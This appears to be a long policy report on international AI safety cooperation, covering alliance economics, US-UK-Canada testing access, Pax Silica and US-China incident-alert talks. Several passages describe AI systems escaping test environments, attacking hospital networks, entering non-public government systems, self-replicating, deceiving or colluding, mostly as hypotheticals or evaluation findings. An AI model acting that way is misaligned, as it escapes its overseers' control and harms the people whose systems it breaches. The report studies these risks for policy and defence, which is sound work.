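Scientists can express the size of a nuclear explosion as a single number, and the explosion shakes the ground far beyond the test site. A training run produces no such signal, although a very large data centre is hard to hide. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to the size of an explosion, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they do.

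Governments also controlled nuclear weapons technology, while private companies develop most advanced AI. The American government could explain the locks on its own weapons to Moscow, but it would have to involve OpenAI to share that company's safety methods, and a Chinese company might not tell its own government everything it learned. Hatz notes other differences that critics have raised, including AI's many civilian uses, disagreement about its risks and the speed of its development.

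Speed may be the most serious of these. The United States and the Soviet Union took 14 years to get from their treaty to the joint experiment. Several generations of frontier models can appear in a year, so a verification method could be out of date before diplomats agree to use it.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear comparison and concluded that it can still be useful where the technologies differ. Policymakers can learn from a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would probably fail for AI. The nuclear cases are poor evidence that a particular AI agreement would succeed, but better evidence that bitter rivals can share safety knowledge when each benefits from the other's precautions and can limit what it reveals.

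### What publication does not transfer

A common objection to these concerns is that researchers already publish most safety work. Chinese developers can read the Alignment Project's papers as soon as American developers can. A formal agreement to share such findings would add little risk, and restricting their publication would deprive American developers of them too.

Publishing a paper about an unreleased model does not give readers access to the model. Anyone can read AISI's account of how GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network, but only AISI and a few others could test an early version with its safeguards off. Such access would let a rival study the model's abilities directly and perhaps use its answers to train another model.

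Papers also tend to leave out data. A company may describe how it collected human ratings without releasing them, or report how often attacks got past its safeguards without publishing the successful attacks. Private reports between an institute and a developer can describe flaws that have not been fixed, which a rival that received the reports could use to attack the product.

Practical know-how is harder to define. It includes the settings that researchers tried and rejected, the faults they learned to recognise and the judgment they gained by running many experiments. In the International Network's first joint test, expert teams had to exchange code and logs to find out why their scores differed. Ding similarly found that engineers could not transfer complex nuclear technology by description alone.

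Companies have also become more selective about what they publish. OpenAI in 2020 and Google in 2022 released research on how a model's abilities depend on computing power, data and design. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that AI companies re-establish the norm of publishing such research. It argues that most leading companies in the United States and China probably understand these general measurements already, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries.

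The extra risk of cooperation therefore comes mainly from what the partners exchange beyond their papers. A workshop on published alignment methods adds little risk. If Chinese researchers worked on a joint project inside an American laboratory for a year, the added risk would be much greater, even if every paper from the project were public, because they would take home what they had learned about running the experiments.

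## The case for coordinating with allies and the case against

When one country pays for safety research and publishes the results, its allies benefit without paying. In the 1960s, economists modeled the same problem in military alliances. Their model helps explain what the United States can expect from its allies' institutes and what it could offer them in return.

### Who pays for shared protection

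Suppose two allies can each run a research programme that costs 10 and gives each ally a benefit of 6. If only one pays, it loses 4 and the other gains 6. If both pay, each gets 12 in benefits for a cost of 10, a gain of 2. But each would do better by leaving the work to the other, so without an agreement neither pays and both gain nothing.

Now suppose one ally is larger and each programme is worth 12 to it, perhaps because it has more companies and power grids to protect. It runs a programme whatever the other does, because it gains 2 even if it pays alone. The smaller ally gets 6 for free and would lose 4 by running a second programme. The larger ally pays the whole cost but receives only two-thirds of the benefit.

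The second programme would still be worth running, since it would bring the two countries a combined benefit of 18 for a cost of 10. The larger ally could offer the smaller one something worth more than 4 in return for running it, and would gain overall if the offer cost it less than 12. Early access to an American model could be such an offer, because it is worth a lot to a foreign institute and the United States gives up fairly little by granting it.

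Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked out the general version and applied it to NATO. In their example, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence on its own, and Little Atlantis would buy 4. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis still buys 10, and Little Atlantis buys none because it already has more than it wanted. The total is also too low for the alliance, because Big Atlantis ignores what an eleventh unit would be worth to its ally. In a more realistic version, Little Atlantis spends some of its savings on extra defence, but still pays less than its share.

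NATO's figures for 1964 partly fit the model. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal, the second-smallest economy in the table, spent 7.7%, but it was fighting colonial wars in Africa. If the 14 members are ranked by size and by the share they spent, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.5, or 0.7 without Portugal. (Identical rankings would give 1.)

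Later studies gave the theory less support. Large countries have wider military interests, so their higher spending does not prove that small ones are free-riding. *Free-riding in alliances* (Neumayer and Plumper, 2015) therefore examined how the smaller NATO members responded to changes in American and Soviet spending between 1956 and 1988. Most of them did free-ride, but the smallest did so no more than the others. *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia* (Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen, 2023) also found no support for a link between size and free-riding from 2009 to 2019. *Net spills among NATO allies* cites a 2021 study of 204 alliances that found little evidence of free-riding and attributed low spending to other causes, such as the savings allies make when they specialise.

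Public budgets for AI testing do not fit the model either. Britain's economy is much smaller than that of the United States, but it spends about eight times as much on AISI as the United States does on CAISI. By these figures, the United States looks more like the free-rider, though they exclude the National Security Agency's classified tests and American companies' safety work. Britain may be willing to pay because AISI also brings it benefits that other countries do not automatically share, such as early knowledge of new models and experts who can advise ministers.

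Olson and Zeckhauser expected free-riding to disappear in wartime or when countries felt exceptionally insecure. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces grew. If allies come to see AI-assisted attacks as an urgent danger, they may likewise spend more on testing even if the United States also spends more.

### What the United States could gain

Independent checks are the best-documented gain from coordinating with allies. When a foreign institute finds a flaw that American testers missed and the developer fixes it, the fix protects American customers as well as foreign ones. AISI's tests in 2025 led developers to fix flaws, though nobody knows how many of those flaws American testers would have found on their own.

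Dividing the work among allies saves money, because CAISI can learn from AISI's simulated networks while its own staff work on something else. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in about 2020 that the United States and its allies accounted for more than two-thirds of the world's research and development. Even a small part of that effort would add a lot to American safety research. But dividing the work saves money only if countries choose different tasks, which they have not always done in cyber evaluations.

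Allies could also warn the United States earlier about faults in AI models. A fault may first appear abroad because a model is handling a different language or facing a different attacker. If the government there alerts Washington quickly, American developers can fix the fault before it causes harm at home. The evidence for this benefit is thin. Britain and Canada used the Five Eyes cyber partnership in June 2026 to urge organisations to act on AI cyber risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), but this was general advice rather than an alert about an incident. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, recommends a system for allies to share information on AI risks and vulnerabilities in real time.

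Countries that help write standards can make them easier for their own companies to meet, and the International Network's first guidance already draws on an American draft. Scott and Pan want NIST to take its work on standards for AI agents to the International Organization for Standardization. It is unclear how much money common standards would save American companies.

Joint research, such as the work funded by Britain's Alignment Project, gives the United States access to researchers it did not train and does not have to pay. CSET recommended more fellowships and exchanges, and closer coordination between science funders. American policy has sometimes worked against this. The June 2026 ban on foreign access, which covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, gave researchers abroad a reason to hesitate before working for an American company.

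Cooperation might also help American companies sell their products abroad. A foreign hospital that buys an American model has to trust that the model is safe and that the supply will continue. A test by its own country's institute can help with safety but not with supply. Scott and Pan report that foreign governments fear a "kill switch" that Washington could use to shut down AI systems and win a diplomatic dispute. Some governments want to favour domestic suppliers or keep data within their borders, though Scott and Pan considered the threat to American sales "more a risk than a reality" in early 2026.

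In CSET's survey of officials from more than a dozen allies and partners, 80% said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. Scott and Pan describe allies as sceptical of American intentions, but they cite no comparable survey, so the size of any change is unknown. They recommend that the United States plan with its allies to keep services running during a crisis. Eleven days after they published this advice, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

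### The risks of cooperation

Every additional partner gives spies and thieves another target, and nobody can get a model's weights back once they leak. If each institute with access to a model had a 1% chance of a serious leak each year, independently of the others, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with two institutes and nearly 10% with ten.

However, foreign testers rarely hold the model weights, so a thief seeking the weights may do better to attack the developer. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, so none was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. The more realistic risks from foreign testers are the loss of reports about unrepaired flaws and the misuse of a model version without safeguards. Governments can reduce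 both risks by limiting who receives the reports and that version.

A second objection is that partners may use what they learn to regulate American companies. The EU AI Office belongs to the International Network and can also fine developers, so a poor result in a joint test could become evidence against an American company. The Trump administration has been trying to move other governments away from strict rules. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed an American-backed declaration that favours growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

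Refusing to cooperate would do little to protect American companies, because the AI Office has its own legal powers to investigate them. It would also give American officials less say in what counts as a fair test. The objection is even weaker for AISI, which has no regulatory power. If Washington is worried about how partners will use shared findings, it can start by cooperating with institutes that are not regulators.

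International work is also slow. The International Network took 20 months from its first meeting to complete its first best-practice document. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, seems impatient with such delays. He called his own initiative "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). But AISI's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that testing does not have to wait for ten governments to agree on a text.

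Some critics object that allies free-ride, because American companies pay to build the models and foreign governments benefit from studying them. Lanoszka (2015), in *Do Allies Really Free Ride?*, argues that this charge is often mistaken in military alliances. A weak country has the most to lose if its protector abandons it, so depending on another country is risky. A country may also spend little on its military because it does not feel threatened or because it has made a deal. Several European governments, for example, gave up the idea of building nuclear weapons because the United States wanted them to, and then relied on American ones.

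Something similar may be happening with AI. The administration's AI Action Plan encourages allies to adopt American technology, so their dependence on it is partly an intended result of American policy. Free-riding also does little harm when the benefit is a published paper. The larger loss is the useful work allies would have done if someone had given them a reason to.

### Access as leverage

The strongest argument against generous cooperation is that control over access gives the United States bargaining power. Foreign governments want American models and chips, so Washington can ask for something in return. If it promised every ally permanent access, it would have less to offer later. Its warnings also carry weight only if other countries have something to lose. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported one such warning in August 2026, a draft American letter telling 35 countries that they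 could not also join China's rival AI framework.

But using this leverage can also weaken it by giving partners a reason to look for alternatives. In Lanoszka's account of the Cold War, doubts about American protection partly explain why Britain wanted its own nuclear weapons in the 1950s. West Germany, France and Italy later planned to develop nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the plan when he returned to power, but France went on to build its own bomb. American pressure helped persuade other allies to give up the idea of acquiring nuclear weapons, but they first used the possibility to win firmer commitments from the United States.

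Access can be conditional and still reliable. Washington could require a foreign institute to meet security standards, share its findings and wait for American agencies to test first. The institute could plan around those conditions, but not around an open-ended request like the one the White House made in September 2026. In the earlier example, an ally will not spend 10 on a programme in return for access it expects to lose.

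### Three ways to organise the work

Loose networks, agreements between two governments and a joint project to build AI would each ask something different of the United States.

| Design | What the partners do | Main benefit to the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose network | Compare methods and publish guidance | Influence over common standards at low cost | Slow, with no power to secure access or settle disputes |
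| Bilateral agreement | Test models together and exchange private findings | Fast help from a partner it has chosen | Either government can change its mind, and other allies are left out |
| Allied public-private partnership | Train frontier models together at secure sites | Shared costs and less competition between allied developers | Very expensive, and the United States would give up some control |

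In 2024, Belfield proposed a partnership of this kind as one of four linked ideas. Countries would first regulate the largest training runs at home. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would grow out of the network of safety institutes. Its members would begin with evaluations and then agree on safeguards, monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would prevent countries without approved regulation from importing the most advanced chips. To enforce it, governments would register each chip and carry out random audits.

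Under the partnership, the United States, its allies and AI companies would carry out frontier training runs together. They would start with a pilot project, invest more if it went well and gradually bring in the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than one run by a single company or government. It would also ease the competition between American developers, which uses up much of a national lead in the race models.

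The proposal relies on frontier models becoming too expensive for almost any company. Belfield calculated that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and that another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need tens of millions of chips, about 5 gigawatts of power and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors have been willing to pay so far, as Anthropic's share sale showed, so companies may need government money less than Belfield expected. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if computing power stopped driving progress or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

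There are political obstacles too. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, and the network that Belfield hoped would become an agency has instead focused on measurement. A joint project would give allies a more secure share in frontier AI, but it would also put a great deal of power and many of the most valuable secrets in one organisation.

Scott and Pan suggest more modest measures, such as research consortia, cross-border fellowships and AI attachés at American embassies who would mainly promote American and allied technology. They also want the United States and Britain to share their evaluation results with more countries. These steps could begin without a treaty, although results that affect national security would probably have to stay within a smaller group.

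A bilateral agreement with clear terms on access looks like the most practical next step. The 2024 memorandum between the American and British governments did not prevent the interruption in September 2026, but a new version could specify how long American agencies may test a model before AISI receives it and require notice of any longer delay. A determined president could still ignore these terms, but they would make a sudden change harder to present as routine.

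### What Pax Silica covers

Pax Silica, the American government's main AI initiative with partners, concerns supply chains rather than the safety of models. The United States launched it on 12 December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined soon afterwards, and India followed in February 2026. The EU signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

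On 15 November 2026, ten of the initiative's members signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department's list, as given in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), consists of Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. These are the initiative's first nine members plus India. The EU did not sign. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, incorrectly counted nine governments.

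The declaration describes two kinds of asset that the signatories want to protect. Sensitive technologies include materials, software, components and know-how that could give a hostile country a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The governments also proposed five working groups, on:

- policies that encourage innovation;
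- the use of AI in important industries;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- secure hubs for trade and investment;
- the security and resilience of "super intelligence".

The reported terms do not cover testing models before release, exchanging evaluation results, funding alignment research or sending alerts when a model causes an incident. The working group on security and resilience could take up some of these subjects, but the declaration does not appear to require it to. The declaration also grants no automatic access to controlled technology, does not name China and lists no banned suppliers, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026). It creates no treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

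Pax Silica's funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance, 25 times CAISSI's annual budget, into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

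Pax Silica could still help safety research indirectly, because governments that protect chips and technical secrets together may come to trust one another with sensitive test results. Six of the ten signatories also belong to the International Network. But network members Canada, France, Kenya and the EU did not sign the declaration, so Pax Silica would be a poor replacement for the network. Canada's absence matters most for alignment research, because Canada helps fund the Alignment Project.

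### How Britain and Canada are preparing

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, two days after news broke that AISI could again have early access to American models. The partnership began in May 2024, before the interruption in access, but its new terms would be useful if that access became unreliable again.

The Cabinet Office lists three kinds of work. The two governments will develop compatible security standards and look for areas where common international standards would help. They will share more information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. Their institutes will regularly exchange findings about frontier models and how to test them, and will consider staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement gives no budget or timetable and does not commit either side to a staff exchange.

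Both governments have also been seeking wider support. On 18 September, Canadian minister Evan Solomon brought together ministers from like-minded countries to discuss cooperation on AI safety. Three days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Canada took these steps before the White House's request became public, but both governments already knew about the June ban on foreign access.

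Countries like these are often called middle powers. They have good researchers and diplomatic influence but no AI industry to match those of the United States or China. By working together, they could share the cost of test networks, accept one another's results and bargain jointly for access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI act as a neutral technical mediator, which would give these countries another role. The EU is investing in its own computing centres, called AI Factories, partly to reduce its dependence on American technology.

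The main obstacle to a middle-power programme is access to models, not money. AISI and the Canadian institute together have about $87 million a year, most of it British, which is nearly nine times CAISSI's budget. But without American consent they would have to rely on open-weight models, so they could give little early warning about the newest closed models.

Such a programme would mostly add to American capacity. American developers could read its published research, and the United States belongs to the Five Eyes channels that Britain and Canada plan to use for sensitive reports. The programme would also be a useful alternative source of tests if CAISSI lost more staff.

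The United States could lose influence in other ways. If Britain, Canada and the EU agreed on security standards without it, American companies might have to follow rules their government had not helped write. Governments could also make early testing a condition of public contracts, or buy fewer American products. Neither Britain nor Canada has announced such a condition, and both still describe their partnership as part of a wider alliance.

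For now, the partnership is more of an opportunity than a threat for Washington. It would become more of a threat if further interruptions convinced allies they needed to replace American technology rather than test it. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could reduce that risk with little effort by joining the planned evaluations and contributing its own methods while the British and Canadian terms are still open.

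## Safety talks and research contacts between the United States and China

Britain and Canada work with the United States on AI safety as allies, but China is its main competitor in AI. Chinese companies also make the strongest open-weight models, so American security depends partly on how careful those companies are. The American and Chinese presidents met three times between May and November 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for incident alerts, but they have published very little about how it will work.

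### Who does safety research in China

China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which existing Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The association is a point of contact for foreign institutes, but its members do the research and testing.

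Some of the most detailed public tests come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds its own models. In July 2025 its report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gave results for 18 models in seven risk areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Under the laboratory's thresholds, a model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release, and one that crosses the "red line" should not be developed or deployed further.

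No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical weapons. A few reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. None crossed it for cyberattacks, but that result is out of date because a year later Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

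The choice of risk areas may matter more today than the scores. A system could escape human control through deception, self-replication or collusion, and CAISI's list of tasks includes none of these. American government testers might have more to learn from Shanghai about these risks than to give away.

Chinese companies have also begun to take precautions that somewhat reduce their models' performance. In October 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement and is still capable at hacking. The method suits open-weight models because users can remove safeguards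 fairly easily, but to restore a missing skill they have to find suitable material and train the model on it.

It is less clear how seriously the Chinese government takes the most extreme risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion among unnamed experts and officials. Participants noted that Chinese AI law already covers misuse, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole, but disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of AGI. In September, when American AI companies called for slower development, the Chinese foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering", according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

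Senior researchers from China and the West have held their own talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Singapore Consensus also has contributors from leading companies in both countries. In July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. These contacts do not bind any government, but they give official negotiators something to build on.

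### What China's draft export controls would restrict

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

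Under these rules a foreign institute could still read Chinese safety papers, study published weights and test a closed Chinese model through its ordinary interface. The Chinese side might need a licence for closer cooperation, such as letting AISI run an unreleased Chinese model on British servers or explaining an unpublished training method to American partners. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

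The draft therefore draws roughly the same line as American critics of technical cooperation, between published findings and the unpublished models and know-how behind them. Foreign testers may soon need Chinese as well as American consent, particularly if more Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Participants in the July discussion had already noticed Chinese developers becoming less open under commercial pressure.

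### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Their presidents had agreed to the talks at a meeting in San Francisco the previous November, according to Fudan University.

Talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

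Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during about eight hours of talks that also covered trade. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected to discuss both open and closed models. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The Chinese delegation did not speak to reporters. China's commerce ministry later called the session the countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

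Four days later Xi met Trump at the White House. Xi argued for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). By the end of the visit both governments had announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's statement used "AI" throughout.

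The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Much as they had in September, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation and Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. Two days before the summit, they had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting may therefore have served as that round.

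A fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of 5 December 2026 it had not taken place.

### What the two governments say they agreed

The American and Chinese accounts match on incident alerts and on little else.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in September | The State Council announced the same channel, for "AI incidents"; the summary of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention it |
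| Exchange of test practices | On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release | Public summaries did not mention it |
| Human involvement in military decisions | On 20 November Bessent said the presidents had agreed on it in Shenzhen | The summary of the meeting quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control, but did not mention military uses |

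ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September statements, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms the Chinese one. The two governments have therefore publicly committed to creating a channel, but neither has announced that the channel is working.

The evidence for an exchange of test practices is what Bessent said before the meeting, as reported by The Straits Times. He did not list the exchange among the results when he returned. It may have happened privately, or the two sides may have postponed it.

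The account of the military agreement comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". A ship's defensive gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second.

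The official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is compatible with either version. It says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work.

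Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement that Bessent described would cover far more decisions. But both countries declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at an international summit in Spain in early 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. That is a reason to wait for a written text before treating Bessent's account as a firm commitment. ABC News reported that the two countries also made a more conventional promise at the September summit, to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

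### What a working alert needs

Suppose AI agents being tested by a Chinese company escape the test environment, break into computers at several American hospitals, and use them to attack other networks. American investigators trace the attack to China and have to decide whether it was accidental or deliberate. A useful alert would reach them before they decided.

The two governments would need to settle five things in advance.

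| Part of the alert | Question to settle | What is public as of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which incidents require an alert? | Only a general description: serious incidents that reach a "national security level" |
| Sender | Which office sends it, and who receives it? | Nothing about the channel's staff |
| Content | What must the alert include? | Nothing beyond notice of a serious incident involving a country's models |
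| Check | How can the receiver tell whether it is true? | Nothing |
| Response | What should each side do next, and how quickly? | Nothing, except that Bessent wants alerts to be prompt |

Bessent's phrase "national security level" would clearly cover an attack on hospitals, but most cases will be less obvious. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a more precise threshold for an alert. It first rates the harm on a five-level scale. If the harm alone is not severe enough, an incident can still justify an alert if containing it requires several countries or if it causes irreversible harm with effects abroad. A near miss also counts if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries may share.

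The choice of threshold could affect how an incident from June 2026 is classified. During an internal OpenAI exercise that month, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The incident would probably fall short of a "national security level", but it could count as a near miss under the more precise test because other developers' agents might do the same thing.

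A low threshold has a cost too. If each side sends several alerts a week about minor faults, officials may stop reading them carefully.

The sender has to learn of an incident quickly and have the authority to tell a rival about it, and neither is certain. The Super Intelligence Force is still building the system that American developers would use to report breaches to the government, and a Chinese developer might hesitate to admit a mistake to its own authorities. The officials who negotiated the channel work mainly on finance and trade, so they would need technical staff who could answer questions.

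*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* makes recommendations for a dedicated channel and finds that existing links fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. These links include hotlines between the two capitals and between the defence ministries. A call on either hotline could reach a senior official who knows nothing about AI when the caller needs an engineer.

In the hospital example, the Chinese government would at least need to identify the model, say when it escaped and describe what it was trying to do. It should also list the network addresses the agents were using and any known way to stop them. A short first message could go out within minutes, with technical details to follow, because waiting for a complete report would make the warning too late to be useful.

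**A way to check it.** A government that had ordered the attack could also send an alert and call it an accident. Suppose that American officials start out thinking an accident and an attack are equally likely. They believe that after an accident China would send an alert 80% of the time, and that after an attack it would send a false one 20% of the time. If an alert arrives, the chance that the event was an accident rises from 50% to

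0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If no alert arrives, the same reasoning lowers it to 20%. A channel therefore makes silence more suspicious, which is useful if the silence does point to an attack but dangerous if the sender's office was closed or officials in Beijing decided that the incident fell just below the threshold.

The alert would be more convincing if it included something an attacker would not want to give away. For example, if the Chinese message contained a command that shut the agents down, American engineers could test whether it worked. If the model's weights were public, they could also run it themselves and compare its behaviour with the attack. A plain statement that the attack was unintended would prove much less, because a real attacker could easily send the same statement.

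Each government needs to know how the other will respond to an alert. They could agree to acknowledge an alert within an hour, ask cloud companies to shut down the affected servers, and delay any retaliation for a fixed time while engineers investigate. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for sending an alert and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical fault could therefore look like an attack even after the channel opens. Regular drills would help, partly by testing whether each side answers alerts.

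### The case for staying in contact

Neither country gains if the other loses control of a powerful AI system. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in either country can attack computers in one as easily as in the other. The Carnegie Endowment made this argument before the Beijing summit, pointing out that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. It expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

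Some dangers could also begin in a third country. A Lawfare article arguing for an AI hotline describes a scenario in which China learns that another country's AI system is building up resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to act together. In another scenario, an American military drone malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the American commander needs to tell the Chinese military that the drone's movements are unintended.

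Daniel Castro, whose argument ITIF summarises, thinks the two countries could do joint research, report incidents and test models for weaknesses without adopting common laws. This suits an American government that opposes international regulation. In the race models, less enmity between rivals also reduces the pressure to cut corners on safety, but there is no evidence yet that these talks have reduced enmity.

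### Reasons to doubt the talks

A weak agreement can be worse than none if it makes a government less careful. If American commanders believed that China always kept a person involved in its military decisions, they might prepare less for a fast automated attack. The risk is greatest for the military agreement, because an outsider cannot easily see whether a weapon waits for a human decision, and a country could change its software after an inspection. The incident channel carries less of this risk, because a warning can be useful even if the receiver doubts everything else the sender says.

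Talks also give each side a chance to gather intelligence. An American alert about a Chinese model could reveal how American agencies watch foreign networks. An alert describing an unrepaired flaw could help Chinese hackers find it. Exchanging test practices might show which dangerous abilities American testers can detect and which they miss. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. The research on shareable topics supports this approach, because it rates written procedures as less risky to share than tests.

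Finally, no court or inspector can enforce any of these promises. An incident channel works only if both governments choose to use it, and they may be least willing during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, American officials said China's defence minister had declined a call from his counterpart.

Some former officials would keep the talks narrow for these reasons. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, recommends targeted dialogue combined with maximum pressure. This approach suits the incident channel fairly well, because the channel needs only a few trained people on each side and no transfer of American technology. It suits joint research less well, since pressure and suspicion make it harder for scientists to work together.

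### Chip limits during the talks

The administration has combined dialogue with pressure, though not consistently. During the Beijing summit in May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by about ten Chinese companies, each of which could buy up to 75,000, according to Fudan University. That would allow total sales of about 750,000 chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

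After the meeting, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. He also called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this competition and the military agreement.

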